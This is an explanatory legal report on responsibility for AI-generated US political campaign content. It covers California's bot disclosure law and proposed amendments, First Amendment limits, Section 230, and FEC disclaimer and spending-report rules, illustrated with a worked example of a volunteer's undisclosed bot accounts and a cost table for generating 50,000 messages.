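# Who Is Legally Responsible for Political Campaign Content Made with AI

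## How an AI-made campaign message comes about and who could answer for it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Candidates, parties, outside groups and ordinary supporters in the United States use it to draft speeches and fundraising emails, make attack ads, imitate voices and text with voters. Most of these uses are lawful. In *Generative AI and Electoral Communications*, Chiacchiaro expects campaigns to use it mainly to produce many more otherwise legitimate messages. Legal responsibility becomes an issue when a message is false, imitates somebody, hides its source or breaks a spending rule. That responsibility is hard to assign because several people and companies have usually contributed to the message.

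The user is the person who asks the AI system for the content. The user may work for a committee (a candidate's campaign, a party or another group registered under campaign finance law) or for a consultant the committee pays. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or offers it to the public. The platform is the social network, search engine or advertising service that carries the content to its audience. Congress has passed no law specifically on AI-made political ads (Solender, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, 2026), so older federal law and state law determine who is legally responsible.

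Two disputes from 2026 show that this question arises in practice. The Miami Herald's *Batman, AI and the LA race* reports that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, reposted AI videos a filmmaker had made to support him, and that his campaign did not directly answer when reporters asked whether it had coordinated any videos with outside creators. In Mississippi, the attorney general warned Scott Colom's US Senate campaign that its AI ads appeared to break the state's law on deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered depictions of real people doing or saying things they did not), and Colom agreed to delete the ads, according to Arrington's *AG warns Colom to pull A.I. ads or face injunction* (2026).

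### From prompt to voter

A message begins with a prompt, the instruction that a user gives the model. Chiacchiaro describes three ways a campaign can use a model to produce material. It can use a public chatbot such as ChatGPT. It can build its own tool on top of another company's model. A super PAC (an outside group that may raise unlimited sums) did this for the 2024 Democratic presidential primary, when it made an audio chatbot that imitated the voice of the candidate Dean Phillips. Or a campaign can hire a firm that sells a finished product. With a public chatbot, two parties contribute to the writing, the user and the developer. Hiring a firm adds at least one more, and the firm often rents its model from a developer that doesn't know about the campaign.

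When a campaign uses an AI texting service, a voter may receive a text that nobody at the campaign has read. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* profiled Convos, which asks a client for the candidate's biography, platform, policies and events. It uses them to train an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as posting or sending messages. The agent texts voters first and then answers their questions. Convos encourages campaigns to disclose the AI in the opening text. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* described similar bots, trained to sound like candidates, that hold personalised conversations with thousands of potential voters at once.

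Next, the model generates its output, which can contain claims the user never supplied. Language models sometimes produce invented facts in the same confident prose as true ones, a fault researchers call hallucination. A false statement in a campaign message may therefore have come from the user's prompt or from the model. The two cases look much alike to a voter, but the difference matters to a court that has to decide what the user knew, or whether the developer's product repeated a customer's false claim or generated a new one.

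Someone may or may not then read and edit the text. A campaign that pays for a television spot will normally watch it before it airs, but bulk messages are harder to check. At fifteen seconds each, one person would need about 208 hours, more than five working weeks, to read 50,000 of them. Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, argued in Campaigns & Elections' *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms* that campaigns must take responsibility anyway: "If AI drafts it, the campaign owns it." That is a sensible professional norm, but it is a vendor's proposal, not a rule of law. It also offers little help when the person who ran the AI was not working for the campaign.

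Making and distributing a campaign message can involve paying for a chatbot subscription, a consultant or advertising space. A payment leaves a record of who made it and tends to bring legal duties, because much of federal campaign law applies to spending. Supporters may spend almost nothing on the messages they make. According to TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake*, Charles Curran, who made Pratt's best-known video, has said that he uses Seedance, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, and the campaign maintains that it did not commission the video. A committee that neither ordered nor bought a video can fairly argue that the video is someone else's.

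The message is then posted, either by hand or through an AI agent. In law, "agent" means something different. It is a person authorised to act for another, whose acts can bind that other person, such as a campaign manager who signs a contract for the campaign. Software is not a person and cannot be sued or fined, so courts and regulators have to identify whoever set it running. In their 2023 essay *Who's Accountable for AI Usage in Digital Campaign Ads?*, Schneier and Sanders wrote, "Behind every AI is a human who should be held accountable". But several people are usually involved, and it is hard to decide which of them should be held responsible.

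The last step is delivery. Social networks carry posts, telephone companies carry calls and texts, and broadcasters carry television and radio spots. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasters and telephone calls, but a post on a social network does not pass through a company with a broadcast licence. Platforms mostly store and rank what other people supply, but they can play a larger part. Elon Musk, who owns X, repeatedly re-shared Pratt's content to about 240 million followers, according to Michigan Public's *Spencer Pratt is 'winning the internet'* (2026). A message can also spread further through reposts. The Batman-themed video of Pratt drew more than 5 million views on X, according to *These Strange A.I. Videos Boosted Spencer Pratt's Campaign* (Schneid, 2026), and Pratt himself reposted it to more than a million followers. A candidate can thus greatly extend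 a message's reach without making, ordering or paying for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a volunteer in California wants to defeat a candidate for the US House of Representatives. The volunteer asks a general-purpose chatbot for 50,000 messages against the candidate, each tailored to a particular kind of reader. Some of the messages contain a false claim about the candidate, which the volunteer did not check. An AI agent posts all of them from 200 accounts as ordinary posts, not paid advertisements. The campaign of the candidate's opponent later praises the effort.

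Everyone involved can offer a defence. The volunteer did not know that the claim was false, and may never have seen it. The developer's model wrote the words, but only because a customer asked, and the developer published nothing. As far as anyone knows, the campaign did not request the messages or pay for them. The platform supplied the accounts and the audience but did not choose the content. The false claim has still reached voters, and the targeted candidate wants to know whom to sue or report.

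If a campaign staffer had emailed the volunteer suggested themes beforehand, the campaign's position would be much worse. Praise after the event is weak evidence that the campaign took part. A campaign can sometimes adopt an act that another person has already done in its name, which lawyers call ratification, but it is doubtful that a few kind words are enough. If the volunteer had invented the false claim and told the chatbot to repeat it, the volunteer could not plead ignorance.

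### The legal tools

A rule that makes somebody liable has to specify who can break it (the actor), what that person must do (the act), what the person must have known or intended (the state of mind), what follows (the penalty) and who can bring the case (the enforcer). A California provision quoted by the Miami Herald illustrates the first three. The actor is a person or a committee. The act is to distribute "materially deceptive audio or visual media" about a candidate within 60 days of an election, without a statement disclosing the manipulation. The state of mind is "actual malice" together with the aim of either damaging the candidate's reputation or tricking people into supporting or opposing the candidate at the polls. Actual malice, a term from defamation law, means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and does not require spite. Failing to check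 a claim, as the volunteer did, is usually not enough. The wording of the act can matter just as much. Another California law obliges a committee to label an AI-made ad that it "creates … or originally distributes". On one argument, a candidate may therefore freely repost a supporter's unlabelled video, which Wendy Carrillo, the former legislator behind the law, regards as a loophole to be closed. Penalties range from fines and prison to damages for the target or a court order to take the content down. Depending on the rule, the enforcer may be a prosecutor or attorney general, the injured candidate or an agency. An agency may be slow to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) pointed out that the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, needs four votes out of six to make a rule.

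Federal and state law both apply, with some overlap. The Federal Election Campaign Act covers messages that call for the election or defeat of federal candidates or ask for money, and also some pre-election ads that only refer to such a candidate. The Act generally doesn't regulate which technology a campaign uses, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FCC has separate power over calls and broadcasters. The Federal Trade Commission enforces truth in advertising, but political campaigns have largely avoided its standards on free speech grounds, according to Schneier and Sanders. States regulate their own elections, and their courts hear ordinary claims for defamation and fraud. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reports that about 31 states also regulate political deepfakes. A race for mayor of Los Angeles therefore falls mainly under California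 and city law. The volunteer's target is running for Congress, so federal campaign law applies, and state law may too. Where the two conflict, federal law prevails, and the Act expressly displaces some state rules on federal elections.

These rules must also comply with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. Courts protect political speech most strongly, because voters need to hear arguments about those who govern them, and because officeholders who could punish false campaign claims would be tempted to start with their critics' claims. Speech does not lose this protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. A law that restricts political speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government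 to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Most laws fail this test, often because a narrower rule or a public correction would have been enough. Rules that only require a speaker to disclose something face a milder test called exacting scrutiny. The government must show that the disclosure is substantially related to a sufficiently important interest and that the rule is narrowly tailored, though it need not be the least restrictive one available. The Court applied a form of this test in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) when it upheld disclaimers, the notices of who paid for or authorised a political message. AI labels, which are notices that content was made or altered with AI, seem similar, but courts may still strike them down. In September 2026, a federal judge found that a Montana law requiring such labels on negative political ads was likely unconstitutional,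 according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, limits who can be held legally responsible for online content. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* prints its central rule, that no provider or user of an online service counts as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* summarises an information content provider as someone who creates or develops the content, and adds that states cannot enforce laws that conflict with the section. Courts have read the protection broadly and have dismissed many kinds of lawsuit over a platform's decision to carry or remove its customers' posts. A platform that merely hosted the volunteer's 50,000 messages would therefore have a strong defence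 to a defamation suit. The protection does not cover content that a service helped to create, and it does not apply to federal criminal law. Because "user" in the statute means anyone who uses an online service, a candidate who simply passes on another person's post may also be able to invoke the protection. It is less clear whether the chatbot's developer could do so, because its own model produced the false claim and a court would have to decide whether "another" provider had supplied it.

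## Laws that require bots to identify themselves

Section 230 does little to protect people who set out to produce the content themselves, so the volunteer in the worked example is subject to any rules on automated accounts. California has a bot law, usually called SB 1001, which took effect on July 1, 2019. *I Am Robot* (2019), a client note from the law firm Perkins Coie, described it as the first in the country. Legislators were reacting partly to Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, which the bill's legislative history mentions, according to *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019). The law forbids anyone to use a bot to deceive people in California in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It has several elements, and a case fails if any one is missing.

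### What the California law prohibits

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account on which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are "not the result of a person". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, describes the existing definition differently, as an account "designed to mimic or behave like the account of a person". That wording makes the test whether the account looks human, rather than how much of its activity comes from a person.

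The code sets no percentage for "substantially all". Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, opposed the bill largely because of this phrase. It argued that most malicious accounts are only partly automated, such as when one person runs 100 accounts as a full-time job and software handles some of the likes and reposts. Such a person could fall outside the law. But *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that broadly defends the law, points out that the phrase also keeps an ordinary account from counting as a bot because of scheduled posts and automatic replies.

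The law binds any "person" who uses a bot, including companies, associations and other legal entities. It therefore applies to committees and consultants as well as volunteers. A developer whose model powers someone else's bot probably isn't "using" it. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) contrasted the law with the European proposal of the time, which put the duty on the provider of the system.

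The state-of-mind requirement is the hardest part of the statute to interpret. The user must act "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". The text then adds "for the purpose of knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication". The Knight essay noted that these words could create one intent requirement or two. If there is one, passing off a machine as a person to win votes is enough. If there are two, a prosecutor must also prove that the user knew the message itself was deceptive, and a bot that posed as a retired teacher but described a candidate's voting record accurately might be lawful. The two-requirement reading makes the law much weaker, but it fits the words better because the other reading makes the second phrase redundant.

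The political aim must be "to influence a vote in an election". The statute sets no time limit and doesn't require a message to name a candidate, so using a bot to campaign on a ballot measure months before the vote can violate it. It is less clear whether the statute covers fundraising, because a donation isn't a purchase of goods or services, and asking supporters for money is at most an indirect attempt to influence votes.

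Under *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, a user who discloses the bot is not liable, even if everything else the bot posts is false. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people with whom the bot communicates, but the legislature prescribed no wording or position. The statute's duties are additional to those under other laws, so disclosure is no defence to a defamation claim.

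The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) imposes no duty on "service providers of online platforms", including web hosts and internet providers. It defines an online platform as a public-facing site or app with at least 10 million monthly US visitors or users for most of the past year. The Knight essay took that threshold to mean that the whole law applies only on large platforms. But the enacted ban covers communication on public-facing sites and apps of any size, and the threshold matters only for the exemption. The confusion may come from an earlier version of the bill, quoted by Consumers Union, that defined a bot as an account "on an online platform". In practice, a forum too small for the exemption faces little legal risk, because the ban applies to the person using the bot and not to the site that hosts its posts.

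Finally, the law names no enforcer and sets no penalty. According to an article from ABTL (2019), a California association of business trial lawyers, it is doubtful that private individuals could sue under it. Perkins Coie pointed to the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice. That route suits a company that uses fake reviewers to sell its products, but a volunteer's unpaid posts about a House race are much less clearly a business practice. No enforcement action under the bot law appears to have become public in the seven years since it took effect.

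### Four uses of AI under the law

If a user asks a chatbot for an attack on a candidate and posts the result under the user's own name, the law doesn't apply. The definition of a bot depends on who operates the account, regardless of who wrote the text. Here a person runs the account and decided to publish the post, so the account isn't a bot and has no artificial identity to hide.

The volunteer's 200 accounts are bots because an AI agent posts everything on them. Arguing that a person caused every post by instructing the agent would be a weak defence, because somebody instructs every bot and the definition would then cover nothing. A better defence would be that the volunteer read and approved each post, but doing so for all 50,000 would take 208 hours, and few people could truthfully say they had.

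The volunteer clearly meant to influence a vote, and human-looking names and photographs on the accounts would be good evidence of an intent to mislead readers about who was speaking. The requirement about content is harder to prove. The volunteer didn't know that the claim about the candidate was false, so if the statute requires knowing deception about the message, the false claim doesn't satisfy it. A prosecutor would do better to look for a deception the volunteer knew about. If the volunteer had told the agent to write as a nurse in one post and a veteran in the next, those invented speakers would arguably be part of the content, and the volunteer could not claim not to know about them. Without such evidence, a case against the volunteer depends on a court accepting the one-intent reading.

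For the law to apply to a campaign chatbot that talks with voters, the bot must first count as an online "account". A bot that replies from a social media profile clearly has an account, but a chat window on the campaign's website may not. A service that sends ordinary text messages, as Convos does, may not be "online" as the statute uses the word, since the law covers public-facing websites and applications. Lawyers have generally read the commercial half of the statute broadly. Rubin, Sampson and Van Eecke, in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*, took it to include customer service bots, which are hard to distinguish from a campaign's bot. If the law does apply, a campaign that identifies the bot in its opening message is safe. A campaign that gives the bot a human name and doesn't disclose that it is a bot is at risk,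 but mainly if the bot also says things that the campaign knows to be deceptive.

In the last case, perhaps the most intimate form of political persuasion by AI, a voter asks a general-purpose chatbot which candidate to support. The voter knows that the answers come from a machine, and the developer hasn't tried to hide it. The law applies only when someone intends to mislead people about a bot's artificial identity, so it doesn't cover this case, even if the answer is wrong or slanted.

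### AB 410, the attempt to widen the law

In February 2025, California Assembly member Lori Wilson introduced a bill to update the statute for generative AI. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have changed the definition of a bot, the duty to disclose and the enforcement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) summarised the amended definition as an automated account or application that a reasonable person could believe is human, and whose actions or posts are substantially all the output of generative AI.

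A person using such a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with somebody, answered truthfully if asked what it was, and did not otherwise try to pass as human. These duties would have applied even without any intent to deceive, and they would have extended beyond sales and elections. The attorney general and local public lawyers could have sued for a court order and a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation.

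These changes would have settled the volunteer's case, because the offence would have been failing to disclose the bot, whether or not the volunteer knew the claim was false. The word "application" would also have removed most of the doubt about the chat window on a campaign's website. Pasting AI text into a personal account would still have been lawful, because the account would be neither automated nor communicating autonomously.

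The size of the penalty is harder to work out because the bill didn't specify how to count violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if a court counted each of the volunteer's accounts as one violation, or $50 million if it counted each post. The bill also required disclosure on first contact with each person, which suits a conversation better than a public post that thousands of people might read.

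The version of the bill before the Assembly committee in the spring placed the duties on the bot itself, which nobody could have sued. The committee moved them to the person who uses the bot. According to the committee's analysis, liability would fall on those who "develop and deploy" bots, but the amended text mentions only users, so a developer that supplied the model would have had a good argument that it had no duties under the bill. The committee also limited the new duties to bots operating without human oversight. It did not specify how much oversight would be enough, so a campaign might have tried to avoid the duties by having a staffer glance over the messages.

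LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 on June 3, 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13 to 0 in July, listing Microsoft among its supporters and no opponents. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost, then held it on August 29, so the full Senate never voted on it.

No direct successor appeared before the two-year legislative session closed in August 2026. The closest law is AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 28, 2026. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), it prohibits businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from representing a customer service chatbot as human, and requires a disclosure wherever a reasonable customer is likely to be misled. Penalties run up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and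 Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) explained that such chatbots can deceive people whether or not the business intends it. That reasoning also applies to a campaign's chatbot, but the law covers only the sale and delivery of goods and services, so California still relies on the 2018 text for elections.

### Newer chatbot laws elsewhere

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots in 2026. However, most of the disclosure laws in force or under discussion protect people as customers.

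According to *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), Utah requires businesses that use generative AI to disclose it when they interact with users, and doesn't allow them to blame the AI for harmful statements. Maine requires a business to disclose a chatbot that might mislead a "reasonable consumer" into thinking it is human. The article describes similar proposals in Colorado and Hawaii. A violation is easier to prove under Maine's test than under California's, because Maine's depends on how the chatbot would strike an ordinary person and not on what its operator intended. These laws might apply to a campaign's online shop, but they are a poor fit for its attempts to win votes, because a campaign isn't a business in the usual sense and the voters its chatbot tries to persuade aren't buying anything. Utah's rule against blaming the AI would be useful for campaigns too, but legislators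 would have to extend it to cover them.

California requires the operator of a companion chatbot to tell users that it is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026). The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*. A bot that imitated a candidate and chatted with the same voter for weeks could conceivably meet this definition, but one that answered a few questions about tax policy almost certainly would not.

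Congress has not passed a bot disclosure law. Senator Dianne Feinstein's Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act would have told the Federal Trade Commission to define automated programs that impersonate human activity online, and the Knight essay warned that the bill's wording could cover scheduled posts and dictation software. The bill died in the 2019–21 Congress. State laws requiring AI labels on depictions of candidates address politics directly, but they apply to what a message contains, not to whether a machine posts it.

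### The free speech objections and the replies to them

Lamo and Calo made the fullest constitutional case for caution. They accept that requiring a bot to identify itself looks harmless, because the requirement suppresses nothing and doesn't name the person behind the account. But it does compel speech, and a law confined to sales and elections singles out certain subjects. Courts therefore can't treat it as a neutral rule about the manner of speaking, like a limit on the volume of a concert. The state has to justify the requirement for each kind of speech it affects. Lamo and Calo think it can do so for electioneering, since free and fair elections are a compelling reason. They doubt that any reason could justify requiring disclosure by all bots in all settings. Some artists, for instance, build accounts that are interesting only because the reader doesn't know whether a person is behind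 them.

This argument is stronger against AB 410 than against the existing law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Assembly committee that a blanket requirement would serve no significant interest and would violate the First Amendment. The committee replied that generative AI is only loosely connected to any human speaker. It cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which she suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as a system makes more of its own choices. The committee added that a bot could discuss any subject as long as it disclosed that it was a bot.

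That reply is weakest for campaigns, because a chatbot trained on a candidate's biography and platform exists to deliver the candidate's message. The committee itself conceded that some bots follow a person's message closely enough to involve that person's rights. Eugene Volokh and colleagues offer a better defence of disclosure in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They argue that the Constitution protects AI output largely for the sake of the people who receive it. A rule that gives listeners more information fits that purpose, so even protected AI speech might have to carry a notice.

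Defenders of SB 1001 disagree about whether its narrowness helps. The Knight essay offered the law as a possible template because it leaves parody, art and research alone. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment, recommended expanding the commercial part of the statute so that it no longer appeared to target political content. A narrow law burdens less speech, but it has to name the subjects it covers, and naming politics exposes it to the strictest judicial review. Weaver (2018), a lawyer who reads the First Amendment literally where AI is concerned, still argued in *Everything Is Not Terminator* that California needed a bot law, though a better one than SB 1001. The election clause seems likely to survive if a court focuses on the deception it requires, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

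Disclosure may also not do much good. Lamo and Calo observed that the worst effects of political bots come from their numbers. Even bots that admit they are bots can inflate a candidate's following or push a topic onto a platform's list of trends. A label on the volunteer's posts would help a reader who stopped to look at one, but it would do less to correct the impression that 200 people were angry with the same candidate, particularly if the platform's ranking system counted all 200.

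The most practical objection is that enforcing these laws can expose anonymous speakers, even when the laws don't require anyone to give a name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever issued it. Lamo and Calo imagine an eccentric but human critic who keeps replying to a local politician's followers. The politician reports the account as an illegal bot. To find out whether it is one, a prosecutor has to pursue whoever is behind it, and the critic can prove to be human only by coming forward.

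Courts have procedures that could limit this harm. When a defamation plaintiff wants to identify an anonymous speaker, many courts follow a version of the test from the New Jersey case *Dendrite*. The plaintiff must notify the speaker, specify the statements at issue and produce evidence for every element of the claim. The court then weighs the harm of unmasking the speaker against the harm to the plaintiff. The targeted candidate in the worked example would probably have to go through a similar process to learn the volunteer's name. California's legislature could have written similar steps into the bot law but included no procedure.

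The bill's first draft would have been worse for people mistaken for bots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) describes a requirement that platforms accept reports of undisclosed bots, respond to them quickly and report regularly to the attorney general. The Knight essay adds that platforms would have had 72 hours to decide whether to label or remove an account. It predicted that platforms would remove accounts whenever in doubt, and that a speaker's opponents would exploit this with false reports. Automated detection can also wrongly flag people who hide their location for privacy, newsrooms that post the same link repeatedly and disabled users who dictate their posts. Legislators dropped these requirements, which spared many innocent users but left platforms with no duty under this law to look for undisclosed bots.

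In 2019 Lamo and Calo could still say that a person accused of being a bot might clear their name by holding a conversation. That no longer works. The Assembly committee cited a study by Kristina Radivojevic and colleagues in which most of the roughly 1,000 participants could not tell human posts from a bot's. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a digital credential that lets people prove they are human without revealing who they are. This would address much of the worry about unmasking anonymous speakers, but it would not show whether a person or an AI was writing, since a real person could obtain a credential and then hand the account to an AI agent.

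## Who paid: federal disclaimers and spending reports

Under federal campaign finance law, whoever paid for a message is usually responsible for it. That person may have to put a disclaimer on the message and report the spending to the FEC. These duties fit a television ad, which someone has to buy, much better than the volunteer's 50,000 unpaid posts.

### Which messages need a disclaimer

The FEC's disclaimer rule is section 110.11 of its regulations, titled *Communications; advertising; disclaimers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It is stricter for committees than for others. A committee must put a disclaimer on all its "public communications", on its public websites and apps, and on any e-mail it sends in more than 500 substantially similar copies. Everyone else needs one only on public communications that expressly advocate a candidate's election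 or defeat or ask for contributions.

The rule also covers every "electioneering communication", whoever makes it. This is a broadcast, cable or satellite ad that refers to a federal candidate in the 60 days before a general election or the 30 days before a primary. For a House or Senate race, the ad must also be able to reach at least 50,000 people in the district or state. Online posts are not electioneering communications.

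The eCFR's *Scope and Definitions* gives two tests for express advocacy. A message qualifies if it uses a phrase such as "vote for", "defeat" or "reject the incumbent", or if a reasonable person could only read it, as a whole, as a call to elect or defeat a candidate. A post that only accused the candidate of taking bribes might fail both tests. Some of the volunteer's messages would therefore probably be express advocacy and others not, depending on the model's wording.

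If a campaign paid for the message, the disclaimer names the campaign's committee. If someone else paid and the campaign authorised the message, the disclaimer names the payer and says the campaign authorised it. If no campaign authorised it, the disclaimer must say so and give the payer's full name and a street address, telephone number or website. On an internet ad, readers must be able to see the disclaimer without clicking. When a full disclaimer would fill more than a quarter of the ad, the payer may use a short version with a link or pop-up. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the disclaimer rules appear to apply to AI-made ads but don't require any mention of the technology.

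Most of these duties depend on the term "public communication". The eCFR's *Public communication* defines the term to cover broadcasting, newspapers, magazines, outdoor advertising, mass mailings, telephone banks and "any other form of general public political advertising". Online content counts only if somebody placed or promoted it for a fee on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. The volunteer used other people's platforms but paid them nothing, so the posts are not public communications and need no disclaimer, even if they tell readers how to vote.

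The regulations also set a numerical threshold for letters and telephone calls. A mass mailing is more than 500 identical or substantially similar pieces within 30 days, and a telephone bank is more than 500 such calls in the same period. Messages are "substantially similar" if they share a template and vary only in details such as the recipient's name, occupation or location. The FEC wrote that definition in 2002, when customising a letter mostly meant filling in blanks. An AI model can give every recipient a different argument, which is arguably a material difference. A committee that sent 50,000 individually written e-mails might claim that no 500 of them were similar enough to need a disclaimer. The FEC could reply that their shared prompt was the template, but the regulations don't settle the point.

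Text messages have had looser treatment still. According to an older law-firm post on LexBlog, the FEC exempted them from disclaimers for practical reasons.

### Why unpaid posts are exempt

Congress defined "public communication" in 2002 without mentioning the internet, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) at first excluded everything online. In 2004 a federal judge ruled in *Shays v. FEC* that this went too far, because some online content clearly was political advertising. The FEC received more than 800 comments on its replacement rule, most of them asking for little or no regulation. It explained its choice in *Internet Communications* (2006).

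The FEC's explanation rested partly on the statute. Since the internet isn't on Congress's list of media, online content can qualify only as "advertising", which the FEC took to mean something a person pays for. The FEC also reasoned that a speaker normally has to pay an intermediary each time to reach the public through television or a newspaper, while posting on one's own website often takes only time and effort. It compared such posting to speaking from a soapbox in a public square. It left out e-mail because sending even thousands of messages cost virtually nothing.

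The FEC had also seen no evidence that online activity posed a significant danger of corruption, the main harm campaign finance law is meant to prevent. Commenters had warned that individuals and small groups couldn't afford lawyers to explain the rules or answer complaints from political opponents, and that some might stop posting.

The same rulemaking created a separate exemption for individuals. Burns (2006), a campaign finance lawyer, reported in *FEC Exempts Uncompensated Internet Activity by Individuals* that the commissioners approved it unanimously. Under the eCFR's *Exceptions to Contributions* and a matching provision on expenditures, a person's unpaid online work to influence a federal election is not a contribution or an expenditure, and neither is their use of equipment and services for that work, whoever owns them. The exemption covers people acting alone or in a group, even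 if they coordinate with a campaign.

The 2006 rule overturned the FEC's earlier view. In 1998 the FEC had told a man named Leo Smith that part of the underlying cost of a website urging people to vote for or against a candidate was an expenditure, even if the site cost him nothing extra.

An AI model probably falls within the exemption. The regulation lists software among the exempt equipment and services, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) added subscription fees and even licensed graphics when it explained the rule. The counterargument is that a model does the work of a writer, which is more than helping the user get online. If the volunteer had hired a freelancer to write the 50,000 messages, the fee would probably have been an expenditure because the exemption is for unpaid work, yet paying an AI company for the same text is probably exempt. The FEC doesn't appear to have ruled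 on this, and it lost its quorum in 2025.

The FEC's concern for ordinary people who can't afford a lawyer is as strong a reason as it was in 2006. The soapbox comparison is weaker, because the volunteer speaks with 200 voices instead of one. The agency left online speech alone mainly because it cost so little, but that low cost now also lets one person imitate a crowd.

### When spending must be reported

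A person who isn't a committee can still have to report "independent expenditures", meaning spending on express advocacy that the person didn't coordinate with a campaign or party. The Federal Election Commission's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5* gives three triggers, each counted per election within a calendar year:

- Spending of more than $250 requires a quarterly report.
- Spending of $10,000 or more, up to the 20th day before the election, requires a report within 48 hours.
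- Spending of $1,000 or more after that day, but more than 24 hours before the election, requires a report within 24 hours.

An investigator could learn a good deal from these reports. The eCFR's *How do political committees and other persons report independent expenditures?* requires the spender's name, address, occupation and employer, along with the payee and the amount, date and purpose of each expenditure. The spender must also certify, under penalty of perjury, whether a candidate or party was involved.

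A group becomes a political committee when it receives more than $1,000 in contributions or makes more than $1,000 in expenditures in a calendar year. It must then register and report regularly. Since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), courts have narrowed this to groups that a candidate controls or whose major purpose is to influence elections. Individuals aren't groups, and according to MultiState, a government relations firm, those who spend only their own money don't have to register, but they may have to if they raise money from others and pass $1,000.

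### What 50,000 messages cost

AI companies charge business customers and software developers by the token, a short piece of text, often part of a word. At about 300 tokens each, the volunteer's 50,000 messages come to 15 million tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens and GPT-6.2 Sol at $10. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same $40 price for that company's model. Another OpenAI price page lists the small GPT-6 Luna at 50 cents.

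| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 50,000 messages | Messages for $250 | Messages for $1,000 | Messages for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $40.00 | $600.00 | 20,800 | 83,300 | 833,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10.00 | $150.00 | 83,300 | 333,000 | 3.3 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $7.50 | 1.7 million | 6.7 million | 67 million |

With one of the two most expensive models, the volunteer's $600 bill would pass the $250 trigger but stay below the other two triggers and the $1,000 at which a group can become a committee. With Sol or Luna, the bill would stay below all of these thresholds. The lower figures are more realistic because short posts attacking a candidate don't need the best model available.

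These prices cover only the finished text. If the instructions for each message ran to 200 tokens, they would add $80 at the top rate and $20 with Sol. Many models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for it. If Sol used another 300 tokens on reasoning for each message, its output would cost $300 and pass the first trigger. The AI agent that posts the messages also uses tokens. But OpenAI charges 40% less for eligible background work that can wait up to eight hours, which would cut the $600 to $360. A volunteer who uses a free or flat-fee chatbot may pay nothing extra.

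For the volunteer, though, the size of the bill probably doesn't matter. If the exemption covers AI fees, neither the $600 nor the $7.50 is an expenditure, so neither counts towards any trigger. Even without the exemption, only spending on express advocacy would count as an independent expenditure, so the volunteer could argue for excluding the cost of messages that merely attacked the candidate.

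### If the volunteer pays to promote the posts

Suppose that ten days before the election the volunteer pays a social network $500 to promote some of the posts, and that the promoted posts urge people to vote against the candidate. Each promoted post is now a public communication and needs a disclaimer with the volunteer's name and contact details. The $500 is also an independent expenditure above $250, so the volunteer has to file a report. The unpromoted posts still don't need a disclaimer.

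The cost of writing the promoted posts might count as well. The Federal Election Commission noted in 2006 that a party committee must treat the cost of producing a paid online ad the same way as the cost of placing it. If the same approach applied to the volunteer and the whole $600 AI bill went into the promoted posts, the total would be $1,100, which would require a report within 24 hours.

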